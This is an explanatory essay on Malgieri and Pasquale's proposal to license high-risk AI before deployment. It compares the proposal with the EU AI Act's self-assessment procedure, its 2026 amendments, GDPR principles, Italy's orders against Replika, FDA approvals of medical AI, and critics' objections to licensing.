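# Malgieri and Pasquale's proposal to license high-risk AI before deployment

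## What EU law requires before high-risk AI is put on the market

*Licensing high-risk artificial intelligence*, an article by Gianclaudio Malgieri of Leiden University and Frank Pasquale of Cornell Tech and Cornell Law School, appeared online in the *Computer Law & Security Review* in November 2023, while the European Union was still negotiating its Artificial Intelligence Act. It argues that high-risk AI should count as unlawful until the company behind it has shown a public authority that the system is secure, non-discriminatory, accurate, appropriate and correctable. Malgieri and Pasquale base the proposal on the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has governed the use of personal data since 2018, and on the European Commission's 2021 draft of the AI Act. The Act became law in 2024, and the EU amended it in July 2026. Some of what they wrote about the Act no longer holds,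 and one part was doubtful from the start.

### Licences and their neighbours

Lawyers call a rule *ex ante* when a product or activity must meet it before it starts, and *ex post* when it is enforced afterwards, through fines, bans or lawsuits. Malgieri and Pasquale read the GDPR as mostly ex post. Its principles bind a company from the first day, but the company doesn't need official approval to begin risky data processing.

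A licence is the strictest ex ante tool because the activity is unlawful until a public authority approves it. Under registration, a company only has to file its details and needs no approval. Under certification, a body, often a private one, decides whether to vouch for the product, and where the certificate is voluntary, a company can sell without one. The AI Act requires a conformity assessment, a check that a system meets the legal requirements before it goes on sale. Skipping the check is illegal, like trading without a required licence. But the manufacturer may carry it out itself, and the sale is lawful even if no authority ever reviews the assessment.

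### The procedure, step by step

For example, a company that develops software for ranking job applicants and markets it under its own name is a provider under the Act, and an employer that uses the software is a deployer.

The provider first works out whether its system is high-risk. According to the European Commission's *Article 6* page, a system can qualify in two ways. It can be a product, or a safety component of a product, for which EU product-safety law requires an outside check before sale, as it does for many medical devices. Or it can have a use listed in Annex III of the Act, such as ranking applicants. The listed uses fall into eight areas: biometrics, critical infrastructure, education, employment, essential services such as credit and benefits, law enforcement, migration, and justice and democratic processes.

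A provider can still exempt a listed system from the high-risk class if it poses no significant risk, for instance because it performs a narrow procedural task or only does preparatory work for a human assessment. The exemption does not apply if the system profiles people, as an applicant-ranking tool does. A provider that uses the exemption must document its reasons and register the system, but it needs nobody's agreement. The European Commission was due to publish guidance on these judgements by February 2026, and its *Draft Guidelines on the classification on highrisk AI general principles* (2026) followed in May. The law firm Freshfields highlights the draft's clarification that human involvement does not by itself take a system out of the class, because classification depends on the system's intended purpose.

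Articles 9 to 15 set the substantive requirements. The company must manage risks throughout the software's life (Article 9) and examine its training and test data for gaps and bias (Article 10). It must write technical documentation that demonstrates compliance (Article 11) and build in automatic logging (Article 12). It must also give employers instructions that let them interpret the rankings (Article 13) and make sure a person can oversee and override those rankings (Article 14). Article 15 requires appropriate levels of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity.

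The system then undergoes a conformity assessment. If it passes, the provider signs an EU declaration of conformity, taking responsibility for compliance, and affixes the CE marking, which is also used on products such as toys and kettles. For most Annex III systems, the provider must also register itself and the system in an EU database. The provider may then sell the system. If a later change that the original assessment did not foresee affects compliance or alters the intended purpose, the system needs a new assessment.

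Public authorities mostly become involved once a system is on the market. The provider must monitor the system in use and report serious incidents, while national market surveillance authorities can demand documents, test systems, order corrections and force a product off the market. Fines for breaching most of these duties reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, according to Eduverse's *Artificial Intelligence Act (Regulation (EU) 2024/1689)*, a summary of the Act as amended.

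### Who does the checking

Under Article 43, providers carry out the conformity assessment themselves for seven of the eight areas in Annex III, through a procedure called internal control. Springlex's *Annex VI Conformity assessment procedure based on internal control* (2024), a reprint of the legal text, lists only three steps. The provider verifies its own quality management system, examines its own technical documentation against the requirements, and verifies that its design process and its plan for monitoring the system after sale match that documentation. This procedure applies to software that ranks applicants, scores borrowers, grades students or assesses claims for benefits.

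The exception is biometrics, which covers remote identification (such as recognising faces in a crowd), biometric categorisation and emotion recognition. Under Springlex's *Article 43 Conformity assessment* (2024), a provider of such a system may choose between internal control and a notified body, an independent organisation that a member state has designated to assess products, if it has applied harmonised standards. These are technical standards that European bodies write at the Commission's request. *Article 43 conformity assessment* lists the cases in which the provider must use a notified body: no harmonised standard or substitute specification exists, the provider has not fully applied the standard, it has ignored a substitute specification, or the standard carries a restriction. Because the standards are late, a provider of biometric AI would today have to use a notified body unless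 the Commission supplied a substitute.

AI inside regulated products is assessed under the law for that product, with the AI Act's requirements added to the assessment. A notified body often carries this out, though some product laws let manufacturers that follow harmonised standards assess themselves. For cars and aircraft, the Act's requirements apply only through their own sector's legislation, under which public authorities approve designs before sale.

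### What the draft left out, and what the adopted Act changed

Malgieri and Pasquale call the draft Act a "timid" ex ante approach and criticize its scope, content and secrecy. They cite the draft's article numbers, some of which changed in the final Act. The transparency duties they cite in Article 52 are now in Article 50, and the confidentiality rule has moved from Article 70 to Article 78. Article 71, which dealt with fines in the draft, now sets up the EU database.

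Malgieri and Pasquale criticised the rules for requiring a conformity assessment only for high-risk systems. Chatbots, emotion recognition, biometric categorisation and deepfakes were classed as "limited risk" and were subject only to a duty to inform people. They thought this plainly inadequate for chatbots, citing a suicide that a chatbot had encouraged.

The adopted Act moved emotion recognition, and biometric categorisation by sensitive traits, into the high-risk class. It also bans emotion recognition in workplaces and schools, except for medical or safety uses. For chatbots, Article 50 still requires only that people know they are dealing with a machine, unless the provider intends the chatbot for a listed high-risk use. General-purpose models, on which most chatbots run, have separate obligations. Deepfakes still need a label but no prior assessment. Since 2 December 2026, however,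 the Act has banned systems that produce sexual images of identifiable people without their consent, if that is the system's purpose or a foreseeable result that the provider has not adequately guarded against.

In other respects, the high-risk category shrank. The 2021 draft treated every system in a listed use as high-risk, and negotiators later added the exemption in Article 6(3). The 2026 amendment also narrowed the product route. AI used solely for convenience, performance optimisation or quality control, with no bearing on safety, does not count as a safety component unless its failure would endanger health and safety. On balance, the Act moved towards Malgieri and Pasquale's position on emotion recognition and away from it on almost everything else to do with coverage.

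Their complaint about content is that a system could pass its assessment without anyone asking whether it was fair. The draft's requirements contained no fairness principle and little on discrimination, power imbalances or vulnerable people. Nor did passing depend on proof that the system complied with the GDPR, even where that law applied. (The GDPR's principles are what the authors would use as licensing criteria.)

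On fairness, the adopted AI Act is better than the draft but falls well short of what Malgieri and Pasquale wanted. Under Article 10, providers must now look for biases likely to harm health, safety or fundamental rights or to lead to unlawful discrimination, and must take steps to prevent and correct them. They must also record the original purpose for collecting any personal data in the training set. Article 9 also requires them to consider the effect on children and other vulnerable groups. The Act still has no general requirement of fairness, so a ranking tool could treat applicants in ways many people would call unfair without breaching any of these provisions.

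The GDPR continues to apply alongside the Act. If a system processes personal data, the signed declaration of conformity must now state that the system complies with the GDPR, but under internal control nobody tests that claim before the system is sold.

Article 27, which had no counterpart in the Commission's draft, requires certain deployers to carry out a fundamental rights impact assessment before first using a high-risk system. They must describe who will be affected, what harm might follow and what they will do about it, and notify the market surveillance authority of the result. They do not need the authority's approval. The duty falls on public bodies, private companies that provide public services, and firms that use AI for credit scoring or for pricing life and health insurance. An ordinary private employer using the ranking software has no such duty. Since the 2026 amendment, deployers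 can reuse parts of the impact assessment they already carry out under the GDPR.

Malgieri and Pasquale also object that the technical documentation was strictly confidential under the draft. They regard it as a kind of justification statement, in which the provider proves that its system meets the law. They want at least a summary published, so that people can contest decisions, complain to regulators or sue.

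Under Recital 167 of the adopted AI Act, in the text from the Council of the EU, those who apply the law should keep confidential what they learn in carrying out their tasks. Article 78 makes this a duty for authorities and notified bodies, and it covers trade secrets and source code. Providers may publish their own documentation but are not required to, and few are likely to do so voluntarily.

The public can look up high-risk systems in the EU database established under Articles 49 and 71. An entry gives the system's purpose, a brief account of its data and operating logic, a copy of the declaration of conformity and usually the instructions for use. Entries for police, migration and border systems are in a section closed to the public, and critical infrastructure systems are listed in national registers. The entries do not include the evidence behind the declaration, so a rejected applicant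 could learn that the provider asserts compliance but not on what grounds.

The adopted Act does give that applicant other tools. Anyone can complain to a market surveillance authority, and a person seriously affected by a decision can demand a clear explanation from the deployer if the decision rested mainly on the output of certain high-risk systems. These tools help people contest a single decision, but they don't provide the published justification for the whole system that Malgieri and Pasquale had in mind.

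### Why self-assessment is not permission

Malgieri and Pasquale describe the draft's conformity assessment as "a form of administrative pre-authorisation", in which assessment bodies under public oversight verify compliance. This is wrong for most of the systems they care about. The company with the ranking software examines its own file, signs its own declaration, registers and starts selling, and no official has the chance to approve or reject the system first. The 2021 draft already prescribed internal control for the same seven areas, so later negotiations do not explain the mistake.

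Malgieri and Pasquale's description is still partly right. The Act makes it unlawful to sell a high-risk system without an assessment, and it requires the provider to assemble proof in advance that an authority can later demand. In that sense the provider does have to justify its system, although it doesn't have to persuade anyone before selling it.

Malgieri and Pasquale describe conformity assessment as justification, which is hard to reconcile with their later statement that high-risk AI faces "neither a ban nor a justificatory requirement".

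The comparison with a licence is fairer where a notified body must take part, because the provider cannot sell the system without that body's certificate. Occasionally the notified body is a public authority. The market surveillance authority takes the role when a biometric system goes through the outside procedure and is intended for police, immigration or asylum authorities or EU institutions. The 2026 amendment also made the Commission's AI Office responsible for the pre-market assessment of certain systems that need a third-party check, chiefly those a company builds on its own general-purpose model and those inside very large online platforms. Notified bodies do the work on the Commission's behalf, and the provider pays. This comes close to licensing, but only for a small group of systems.

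The largest difference between the Act and a licence is the Act's lack of a public authorisation. Malgieri and Pasquale's comparison table describes their model as resting on "a public authorisation", yet they do not list the absence of one among the Act's shortfalls. Extending the Act to chatbots, adding a fairness principle and publishing the documentation would meet all three of their complaints, but the ranking software would still reach the market on its maker's own assurance that it complies.

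### The timetable after the 2026 amendment

As of December 2026, no provider has to follow this procedure yet. The high-risk rules were due to apply from August 2026, or from August 2027 for AI in regulated products. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, entered into force a few days before the August 2026 date and postponed them. The rules now apply from 2 December 2027 for systems in the Annex III areas and from 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. The stated reasons are delays in preparing standards and in setting up national authorities.

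The postponement covers the sections of the Act on classification, requirements and providers' duties. The section containing Articles 43 and 49, on conformity assessment and registration, is not expressly included. This probably makes no practical difference, because no system counts as high-risk until the classification rules apply.

A system already on the market before the relevant date is exempt from the high-risk rules unless its design changes significantly, although systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030. According to the recitals to the amendment, one lawfully sold unit is enough to exempt later units of the same type and model. A company that sells its first copy of a ranking tool to a private employer in November 2027 could therefore keep selling the unchanged design without ever assessing it.

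The Omnibus keeps the registration requirement. Providers of high-risk systems must supply the same information as before, and providers that claim an exemption under Article 6(3) must still register. But the second group no longer has to list the member states where the system is available or give a short summary of the grounds for treating it as not high-risk. The database will therefore still show which exemption a provider claims, but not why.

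## Malgieri and Pasquale's argument for a licence

Malgieri and Pasquale want licences to supplement fines and lawsuits, which they think usually come after the damage. Much of the proposal goes back to *Licensure as Data Governance*, Pasquale's 2021 essay for the Knight Institute about licensing companies that collect and analyse personal data on a large scale. The 2023 article applies the idea to AI.

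### Why ex post tools fall short

An applicant rejected by ranking software can't see how the software works, and often the regulator can't either. Malgieri and Pasquale therefore expect the known abuses to be a small part of the total. Even when someone discovers an abuse, litigation takes years, and major damage may occur before a court sets a useful precedent. Developers often have far more resources than the authorities that supervise them. Governments also find jobs and growth easier to measure than discrimination, which further weakens enforcement.

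Large companies can treat fines as a cost of doing business. Suppose a company expects to earn €50 million from an unlawful system and puts the chance of a €15 million fine at one in ten. The expected fine is €1.5 million, so launching pays. Under a licence, the company could not lawfully earn anything until an authority had approved the system. (The sum somewhat overstates the difference, because a regulator can also order an unlawful system off the market.)

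Asking for people's consent doesn't solve the problem, because nobody has time to check thousands of companies. AI is also becoming part of products that people can't avoid. Once every car contains it, a buyer who is told about it has no alternative to choose, and a passenger in someone else's car never agreed to anything. Some choices also endanger other people. A buyer might choose a self-driving car that would steer into a crowd to save its driver.

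Explanations are a more serious alternative. The GDPR entitles people to meaningful information about the logic of certain automated decisions, and lawyers long disagreed about whether this amounts to a right to an explanation. According to Loredan's *The Legal Architecture of Explainability by Design* (2026), the EU's Court of Justice arguably confirmed such a right in its 2025 *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* judgment. The ruling helps the applicant legally, but a technical obstacle remains. To challenge a decision, a person needs to know what caused it, and Malgieri and Pasquale think it may be nearly impossible to give the specific reasons for a single result from deep learning systems, such as those that diagnose COVID-19 from lung images.

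### The double bind in Italy

Their most original argument against relying on ex post enforcement comes from two orders that Italy's data protection authority, the Garante, issued in 2023. The first concerned Replika, a chatbot that acts as a virtual friend, romantic partner or mentor. According to the Garante's *Provvedimento del 2 febbraio 2023* (2023), the app asked new users only for a name, an email address and their gender. It did not check their age or block users who said they were minors. The Garante ordered Replika's American developer, Luka, to temporarily stop processing the data of users in Italy, and Luka blocked access from the country. At the end of March the Garante also acted against ChatGPT.

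Malgieri and Pasquale think both orders were warranted. But they write that many users suffered emotional distress after the bans, because people who use a system intensively can come to depend on it. The regulator had to choose between leaving an unlawful system running and hurting its users by stopping it. If the law had required approval before launch, the regulator would have made its decision before anyone depended on the chatbot.

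The logic is sound, but the evidence about users is thin. Malgieri and Pasquale cite two press reports for it, both about Replika rather than ChatGPT. One covers the Italian order. The other, from *Vice*, covers users whose companions had suddenly begun to reject them sexually, which suggests a change in the product rather than the block in Italy. The reports are better evidence that people become attached to chatbots than that the Italian bans harmed them.

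Later events support the complaint about delay. In June 2023 the Garante suspended the order on conditions that included an age gate, a clearer privacy notice and a plan for keeping minors out. Its final decision, *Provvedimento del 10 aprile 2025* (2025), came more than two years after the first order, and Luka challenged it in court. The fine was €5 million, according to *AI*, a notice from the EDPB, the board that brings together the EU's data protection authorities. A licensing body could have set most of the June 2023 conditions before launch. But the first order took effect immediately, so enforcement after launch can be fast once an authority decides to use its emergency powers.

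### Justification as a norm plus proof

Suppose ranking software rejects an applicant, and the provider explains that two gaps in her employment history lowered her score. Even if the explanation is accurate, it doesn't establish whether an employer may lawfully count such gaps against her. That requires a justification, which Malgieri and Pasquale define as a norm external to the system and proof that the decision complies with it. In their proposal, the norm is the law, particularly the GDPR principles.

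One of their sources gives a stronger reason for preferring justification. Loi, Ferrario and Viganò (2020) point out in *Transparency as design publicity* that the properties that matter most morally, such as how errors are distributed across groups, appear only after a system has made many decisions. A postcode can stand in for race, so a lender's software may disadvantage a racial group even though race never appears in the explanation of any single refusal. Conversely, an explanation may make a system look unfair by revealing that an applicant's race affected the result, when the designers included race to even out error rates between groups.

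A justification may also be easier to produce than an explanation. A provider can test a black box on thousands of applicants and measure the results without knowing how it reaches them. But such a test is good evidence only for applicants like those tested, and another employer's applicants may be quite different. Malgieri and Pasquale still keep a role for explanation, since transparency is one of the things a provider would have to prove.

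Malgieri and Pasquale find the idea of justification already in the GDPR, which often forbids something and then allows it under certain conditions. Article 22, for example, is widely read as a ban on significant decisions made entirely by machine. It makes exceptions for consent, contractual necessity and legal authorisation, and people must generally be able to obtain human review and contest the result. They compare this with criminal law, where a justification such as self-defence makes an otherwise criminal act lawful.

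Article 5(2) of the GDPR requires a controller, the organisation that decides why and how to process personal data, to be able to demonstrate compliance. Malgieri and Pasquale infer from this that algorithmic decisions are "illegal by default" until the controller justifies them. This is probably too strong a reading of current law. A duty to show compliance when asked does not forbid a company from starting before anyone asks, and they acknowledge that the GDPR requires no prior authorisation. But they are proposing new law, and a legislature could adopt a presumption of illegality whether or not the GDPR already contains one.

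### What the provider would have to prove

The article turns each GDPR principle into something to prove. Malgieri and Pasquale do not match these principles to their five requirements for a licence (security, non-discrimination, accuracy, appropriateness and correctability), so the right-hand column below is an interpretation.

| GDPR principle | What the provider would have to prove | Closest of the five requirements |
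|---|---|---|
| Lawfulness | The system has a legal basis and, if it decides without a human, falls under an exception in Article 22 | Appropriateness |
| Fairness | It respects people's reasonable expectations and does not discriminate, manipulate or exploit an imbalance of power | Non-discrimination |
| Transparency | People receive meaningful information about its logic and likely consequences | Correctability |
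| Purpose limitation | The data came from people for this purpose, and the algorithm was not built for another use | Appropriateness |
| Data minimisation | The system uses only data that are relevant and necessary for the decision | Appropriateness, non-discrimination |
| Accuracy | The input data are correct and the algorithm produces accurate results | Accuracy |
| Storage limitation | It does not rely on outdated data, and the algorithm is still necessary | Accuracy, appropriateness |
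| Integrity and confidentiality | It does not create security risks that endanger people | Security |
| Accountability | The safeguards work, including the right to contest a decision | Correctability |

The lists correspond only loosely because they have different origins. The five requirements come from the Knight Institute essay, where Pasquale applied them to companies' data practices. "Appropriateness" is the vaguest and broadest of them. It is also the one that would let an authority refuse a secure and accurate system that nobody should use for the proposed purpose.

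The principles suit some high-risk systems, such as software that ranks people, better than others. Malgieri and Pasquale want similar principles to apply even where the GDPR does not. But a provider of AI that balances an electricity grid may process no personal data, so it is hard to see what data minimisation would require of it.

### The procedure

The article does not set out the procedure in one place, so this account combines several passages. A high-risk system is unlawful by default, and the provider must prove that it is lawful. The provider audits the system against the principles and writes a justification statement. A public authority evaluates the statement and decides whether to allow the system on the market. The statement, or at least a summary of it, is made public and used to reassess the risks periodically.

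Malgieri and Pasquale recognise that a company could win a licence with promises and then break them, so they suggest continuing audits and licence renewals. They compare the renewals to those for older drivers, who must show they can still see and hear well enough. They don't say how long a licence should last, or whether an updated model needs a new one. Regulators and courts would keep their powers to act after deployment.

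Prior permission has precedents in European data law. Before the GDPR, Italy allowed companies to process sensitive data only with the data protection authority's prior approval, and French law required authorisation for certain high-risk uses, such as some automatic processing of biometric data. Malgieri and Pasquale mention this history only briefly and don't examine how well the old permits worked, although that might have been the best available evidence for or against their proposal.

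Malgieri and Pasquale point to the United States' Prescription Drug User Fee Act as a model for funding a licensing authority. Under the Act, drug companies pay fees that help fund the Food and Drug Administration, which decides whether their drugs may be sold. AI providers could pay similar fees to fund a licensing authority.

*From Transparency to Justification* (Malgieri and Pasquale, 2022) sets out an earlier version of the proposal in two steps. Some developers would first assess the risks of their own system and certify the result themselves. If the assessment showed a high risk, they would have to ask a strict regulator, such as a data protection authority, for approval. This would spare the regulator from examining every system, but it relies on companies to report that their own products are dangerous, much as the AI Act now relies on providers to decide whether they qualify for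 an exemption. The 2023 article drops this sequence and does not name the authority that would issue licences.

Both versions would begin with the largest companies' most troubling practices and extend to smaller companies only gradually, if at all. The 2023 article gives the example of a trigger that applies when an AI system is used by or affects more than 1 million people. Malgieri and Pasquale add that a small company can also build a dangerous system, such as one that scores students, so they favour lighter duties for small firms over full exemptions.

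The trigger of 1 million people undercuts the main argument for a licence. In the Knight Institute essay, a company that held sensitive data on 1 million people would have to prove its security before collecting more, which makes sense as a limit on growth. But if the same trigger is applied to an AI system already in use, the licence does not protect the first million people. By the time the system needs a licence, many of them may depend on it, and the regulator faces the double bind that licensing was supposed to prevent. A trigger based on the number of people a provider expects to reach would avoid this, though providers would have a reason to underestimate that number.

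### What a licence would allow

The article's clearest case concerns Parkinson's disease. Researchers studied people who had searched extensively for information about the disease on Microsoft's search engine, Bing. Six months before those searches, their mouse movements showed tiny tremors that only machine learning could detect. Malgieri and Pasquale would license health care providers to infer the disease from such tremors for early diagnosis and support. They would forbid the same inference to any company that intends to use it to discriminate or can't show a health reason for making it. General research could continue.

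The same model would thus be lawful in a clinic and unlawful at an insurer, so the licence would have to cover a particular use by a particular kind of organisation, not just the software. Proof of accuracy also matters here, because the tremors distinguished people who searched for Parkinson's, not people diagnosed with it. The researchers only assume that the people who searched include more patients than the general population does. A clinic would presumably need better evidence to get a licence.

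Malgieri and Pasquale treat facial recognition in the same way. A government might reasonably license a specialised database of terrorists' faces, or a system that detects clusters of infection early enough to prevent a pandemic. It should not license the technology for catching speeding drivers or people who cheat on benefits. These judgements are about proportionality, so a system that identified every speeding driver correctly might still fail to qualify for a licence.

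Malgieri and Pasquale use credit scoring as their legal precedent. The US Equal Credit Opportunity Act bars lenders' scoring systems from using race, sex, marital status, religion and several other characteristics. Germany, France and the United Kingdom exclude ethnic origin, political opinion, trade union membership and religious belief from credit scoring. Malgieri and Pasquale suggest that authorities could license a scoring system once its provider has shown an authorised testing body that the system uses no forbidden data.

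These laws show that governments already control what data scoring software may consider. They are weaker support for licensing itself, because they forbid the use of certain data without requiring anyone to get permission first. Software can also comply with such a ban and still use substitutes for the forbidden data, such as the postcodes that Loi and colleagues describe.

### An illustration: software that ranks CVs

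In a hypothetical example, 1,000 men and 1,000 women apply for jobs through a CV-ranking tool, which shortlists 300 of the men and 210 of the women. The rates are 30% and 21%, so women reach the shortlist at 0.70 times the men's rate.

To get a licence, a provider would first have to justify the data it uses. Malgieri and Pasquale give the example of hiring, where an employer looking for the best candidate does not need information about religion, ethnic origin, sexual orientation, marital status or fertility. The provider would have to show that its hiring tool uses none of this information, and that the training data and algorithm were not developed for an unrelated purpose. But the tool could meet these requirements and still mark applicants down for career breaks, which are more common among women. To measure the effect on women, the provider needs to know which applicants are women,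 so it must keep some data for testing that the tool should not use for ranking.

Next, it would have to prove that the rankings are accurate. Suppose independent recruiters reread all 2,000 CVs. If they judge 300 men and 300 women suitable, the tool has missed at least 90 suitable women, or 30% of them, and possibly no suitable men. If they judge 300 men and 210 women suitable, the tool may have made no mistakes by their standard, though the recruiters may themselves be biased. The ratio is 0.70 in both cases, so the authority can't decide on that alone.

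In the first case an authority would have good grounds to refuse a licence, since the tool fails on accuracy and probably on non-discrimination. The second case is harder because Malgieri and Pasquale set no minimum ratio or maximum error rate, and they don't say which principle should prevail when two conflict. They accept that accurate decisions can perpetuate social injustice, and they want accuracy read together with the other principles. But one authority could still refuse the tool at 0.70 while another approved it. This weakens Malgieri and Pasquale's claim that licensing makes the market more predictable for providers.

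The provider can't supply all of the proof. The GDPR principles bind the controller, which in hiring is usually the employer. The employer decides whether a person reviews the shortlist and what happens when a rejected applicant complains. The provider can show that its software makes human review possible, but not that any particular employer will carry it out. The article refers sometimes to controllers and sometimes to providers, without explaining what each would have to prove.

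### What the article leaves unsettled

The scope of the licence varies within the article. Malgieri and Pasquale limit it to high-risk AI in the title and conclusion, and in a footnote they adopt the draft AI Act's list of high-risk uses. But when they criticise the Act, they say that their requirements should apply to "all AI systems before their commercialisation". Companion chatbots like Replika, their best example, were not on the draft's high-risk list, so a licence limited to that list would not have prevented the double bind in Italy. A licence for all AI would have covered Replika, but also low-risk systems such as spam filters.

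Malgieri and Pasquale are also inconsistent about who decides whether a system qualifies for a licence. In their introduction, the provider must "certify" that its system meets the five requirements, but in their comparison table a public authority decides. If certification were enough, the proposal would differ little from the declaration that providers sign under the AI Act, except for its broader principles and the published statement. The presumption of unlawfulness and the word "licence" both make more sense if a public authority decides.

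Malgieri and Pasquale admit that much work remains to define the grounds for refusing a licence and to estimate the resources a first version would need. User fees are an answer to who should pay, but nobody can tell how high the fees would have to be without an estimate of how many systems would need a licence and how long each review would take.

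## Objections to licensing and the replies

Critics of AI licensing doubt that an authority could review so many systems, or review them well. Most were responding to Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, who in May 2023 asked the US Senate for an agency to license the most powerful AI models. Few were writing about Malgieri and Pasquale, who are mainly concerned with particular uses of AI, such as hiring. Some of the criticism doesn't apply to their proposal because it concerns models that can attempt almost any task.

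### Can an authority judge AI in advance?

*AI Regulation Has Its Own Alignment Problem*, by Guha, Lawrence and colleagues at Stanford, sets out the practical difficulties in the most detail. The paper is about US proposals, and its objections to licensing mainly concern large general-purpose models.

Testing a product before sale works best when the testers know how people will use it. Car crash tests, for example, imitate common kinds of accident. A general-purpose model has no fixed task, so it is unclear what a test should imitate. This is a serious problem for licensing a chatbot like Replika, but much less of one for software that ranks job applicants, which an authority can test on CVs.

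Updates complicate licensing. Developers change their systems to fix bugs and keep up with new data, and Guha and colleagues point out that an authority must decide which changes need a new application. If small changes need one, faults will stay in place while the developer waits for approval, but if only large changes do, the small ones could add up to a system very different from the one the authority examined. Malgieri and Pasquale do not specify which changes should need a new application.

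Guha and colleagues also object to proposals that promise accuracy, fairness and privacy as if a system could always have all three. Even some definitions of fairness are incompatible with each other. In the earlier example, a tool shortlists 300 of 1,000 men and 210 of 1,000 women. Suppose that 300 of the men and 210 of the women are in fact suitable, but that the tool sometimes picks the wrong people.

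| | Men | Women |
|---|---|---|
| Suitable applicants who reach the shortlist | 240 of 300 (80%) | 168 of 210 (80%) |
| Shortlisted applicants who are suitable | 240 of 300 (80%) | 168 of 210 (80%) |
| Unsuitable applicants who reach the shortlist | 60 of 700 (8.6%) | 42 of 790 (5.3%) |

The tool shortlists the same share of suitable men as of suitable women, and the people it shortlists are equally likely to be suitable in both groups. Yet it is more likely to shortlist an unsuitable man than an unsuitable woman. If the share of suitable applicants differs between the groups and the tool shortlists some unsuitable people, the third rate must be unequal whenever the first two are equal. A licensing authority would have to choose which rates matter, and Malgieri and Pasquale don't specify this in their fairness principle. But a court hearing a discrimination case would face the same choice,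 so this isn't a reason to prefer ex post regulation.

Another objection is that a licensing agency would be hard to staff, because governments struggle to hire technical experts and the number of AI systems keeps growing. In 2023 the model-sharing site Hugging Face held more than 120,000 models. A single new agency might also duplicate the work of regulators that already know medicine or finance.

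A related objection, from the legal scholars Michael Veale and Frederik Zuiderveen Borgesius, is that the EU's standards bodies are poorly equipped to judge civil rights. Malgieri and Pasquale don't solve this problem. They agree that such bodies would need investment and new powers, but think licensing may have to start in institutions that will adapt to the job.

### The FDA's record with medical AI

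A specialised authority can evidently process a large number of applications. The best available test is the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which already decides whether AI medical devices may be sold. It authorised the first in 1995 and, as Guha and colleagues report, had authorised more than 500 by October 2022. Its public list passed 1,200 in 2025.

It is less clear how closely the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) examines AI devices before authorising them. Most reach the US market through the 510(k) procedure, in which the manufacturer shows, often without a new clinical trial, that its device is substantially equivalent to one already on sale. In *Not all AI health tools with regulatory authorization are clinically validated*, Chouffani El Fassi and colleagues (2024) examined 521 authorised devices and found no published clinical validation for 226 of them, or 43%. In *Early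 Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices*, Lee and colleagues (2025) found that manufacturers had recalled 60 of 950 devices, some of them repeatedly. About 43% of the recalls came within a year of authorisation.

These findings weaken the case for treating a licence as a guarantee of quality. They are weaker evidence against Malgieri and Pasquale's version, which would require a provider to justify its own system rather than rely on its resemblance to an older one. The high share of early recalls also supports their view that an authority needs powers after launch. Still, the FDA's experience suggests that a demanding test may be relaxed once applications pile up and companies press for quick answers.

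Drug approval raises a similar concern. According to Guha and colleagues, the FDA's median review time fell from 2.8 years between 1986 and 1992 to about ten months for standard drugs by 2018. Researchers they cite think the agency may have saved some of that time by accepting weaker evidence. But drug companies have paid user fees since 1992, and these funded more reviewers, so faster decisions alone don't show that standards fell. Malgieri and Pasquale suggest that licence fees could help fund AI regulators too.

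The FDA has a partial solution to the problem of updates. A manufacturer can submit a "predetermined change control plan" with its application, describing the changes it expects to make and how it will test them. If the FDA accepts the plan, those changes need no new application. Guha and colleagues note that the plans, as the FDA first proposed them, allowed updates over time but not use in a different setting or group of patients. The same approach could work for software that ranks job applicants. The provider might retrain it on new CVs under an approved plan, but would need fresh approval to use it for a different kind of job.

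### Earlier permits for using personal data

Malgieri and Pasquale cite as precedents the permits that Italy and France required for some data processing before the GDPR, as the EU's 1995 data protection directive allowed. Companies in Italy needed written consent from the person whose data they processed, as well as approval from the data protection authority, the Garante. In France, the equivalent authority, the CNIL, issued the permits.

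Neither the Garante nor the CNIL could examine every case individually. The Garante issued general authorisations, each covering a whole category of processing, such as employers' use of sensitive data about their staff. The CNIL published "single authorisations" for common uses, including whistleblowing hotlines, and a company that met the conditions only had to file a declaration saying so. For many companies, individual permission was thus replaced by published conditions and self-declared compliance, which looks a lot like internal control under the AI Act.

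This is probably the strongest historical evidence against expecting an authority to examine every high-risk system. But general permits can be useful, because they let an authority set the same conditions for everyone in a routine category and spend its time on unusual cases. An AI authority could, for instance, issue a general permit for simple CV filters and examine each emotion recognition system individually.

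The 1995 directive also imposed a much broader duty on organisations to notify the authority of most automated processing. The GDPR abolished it. According to Recital 89, general notification had created administrative and financial burdens without always improving protection, and lawmakers should focus on processing likely to cause high risks. This is an objection to licensing all AI, which Malgieri and Pasquale sometimes seem to want, but not to licensing only high-risk systems.

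The GDPR kept a weaker form of prior control. If an organisation's impact assessment finds a high risk that it can't reduce, Article 36 requires it to consult the data protection authority before it starts processing the data. The authority then normally has eight weeks to give written advice, and it can use its other powers, including the power to ban the processing. As with the AI Act's exemptions, the organisation itself decides whether its risks are serious enough to require consultation.

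### Who gains from a licence?

In *Licensing is neither feasible nor effective for addressing AI risks*, Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan oppose the idea that only licensed organisations should build state-of-the-art models. They argue that licences would fail to stop dangerous models and would protect the largest companies.

They expect malicious developers to ignore the law. Governments could make data centres report customers who use a lot of computing power, but as training costs fall, this would require ever more surveillance. The computing power needed to train an image classifier to a fixed standard fell by a factor of 44 between 2012 and 2019. Falcon, one of the most capable open-source language models when they wrote, took two months to train on 384 processors, at an estimated cost of under $1 million. They think licensing would gain a few years at best.

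Little of this applies to ranking software. Its provider has to advertise to employers, sign contracts and support the product, so an authority can find it without monitoring data centres. The provider is more likely to evade licensing by describing the product as something else. Guha and colleagues cite Nvidia, which responded to US export limits by designing chips just slow enough to escape them. A provider might similarly market a ranking tool as software for organising applications.

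The objection that licensing would reduce competition is harder to answer. If a licence application cost €500,000, it would take 5% of annual revenue from a company earning €10 million, but only 0.05% from one earning €1 billion. *Licensing is neither feasible nor effective for addressing AI risks* also warns that if a few hiring tools dominate the market, the same software may reject an applicant at every company she tries, whereas separate tools might have given her several chances.

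Malgieri and Pasquale reply that duties can depend on size. The EU's Digital Services Act has extra rules for online platforms that reach at least 45 million people in the EU. The California privacy law they cite covered businesses that handled the data of 50,000 or more residents, households or devices. Licensing could likewise start with the companies able to do the most harm.

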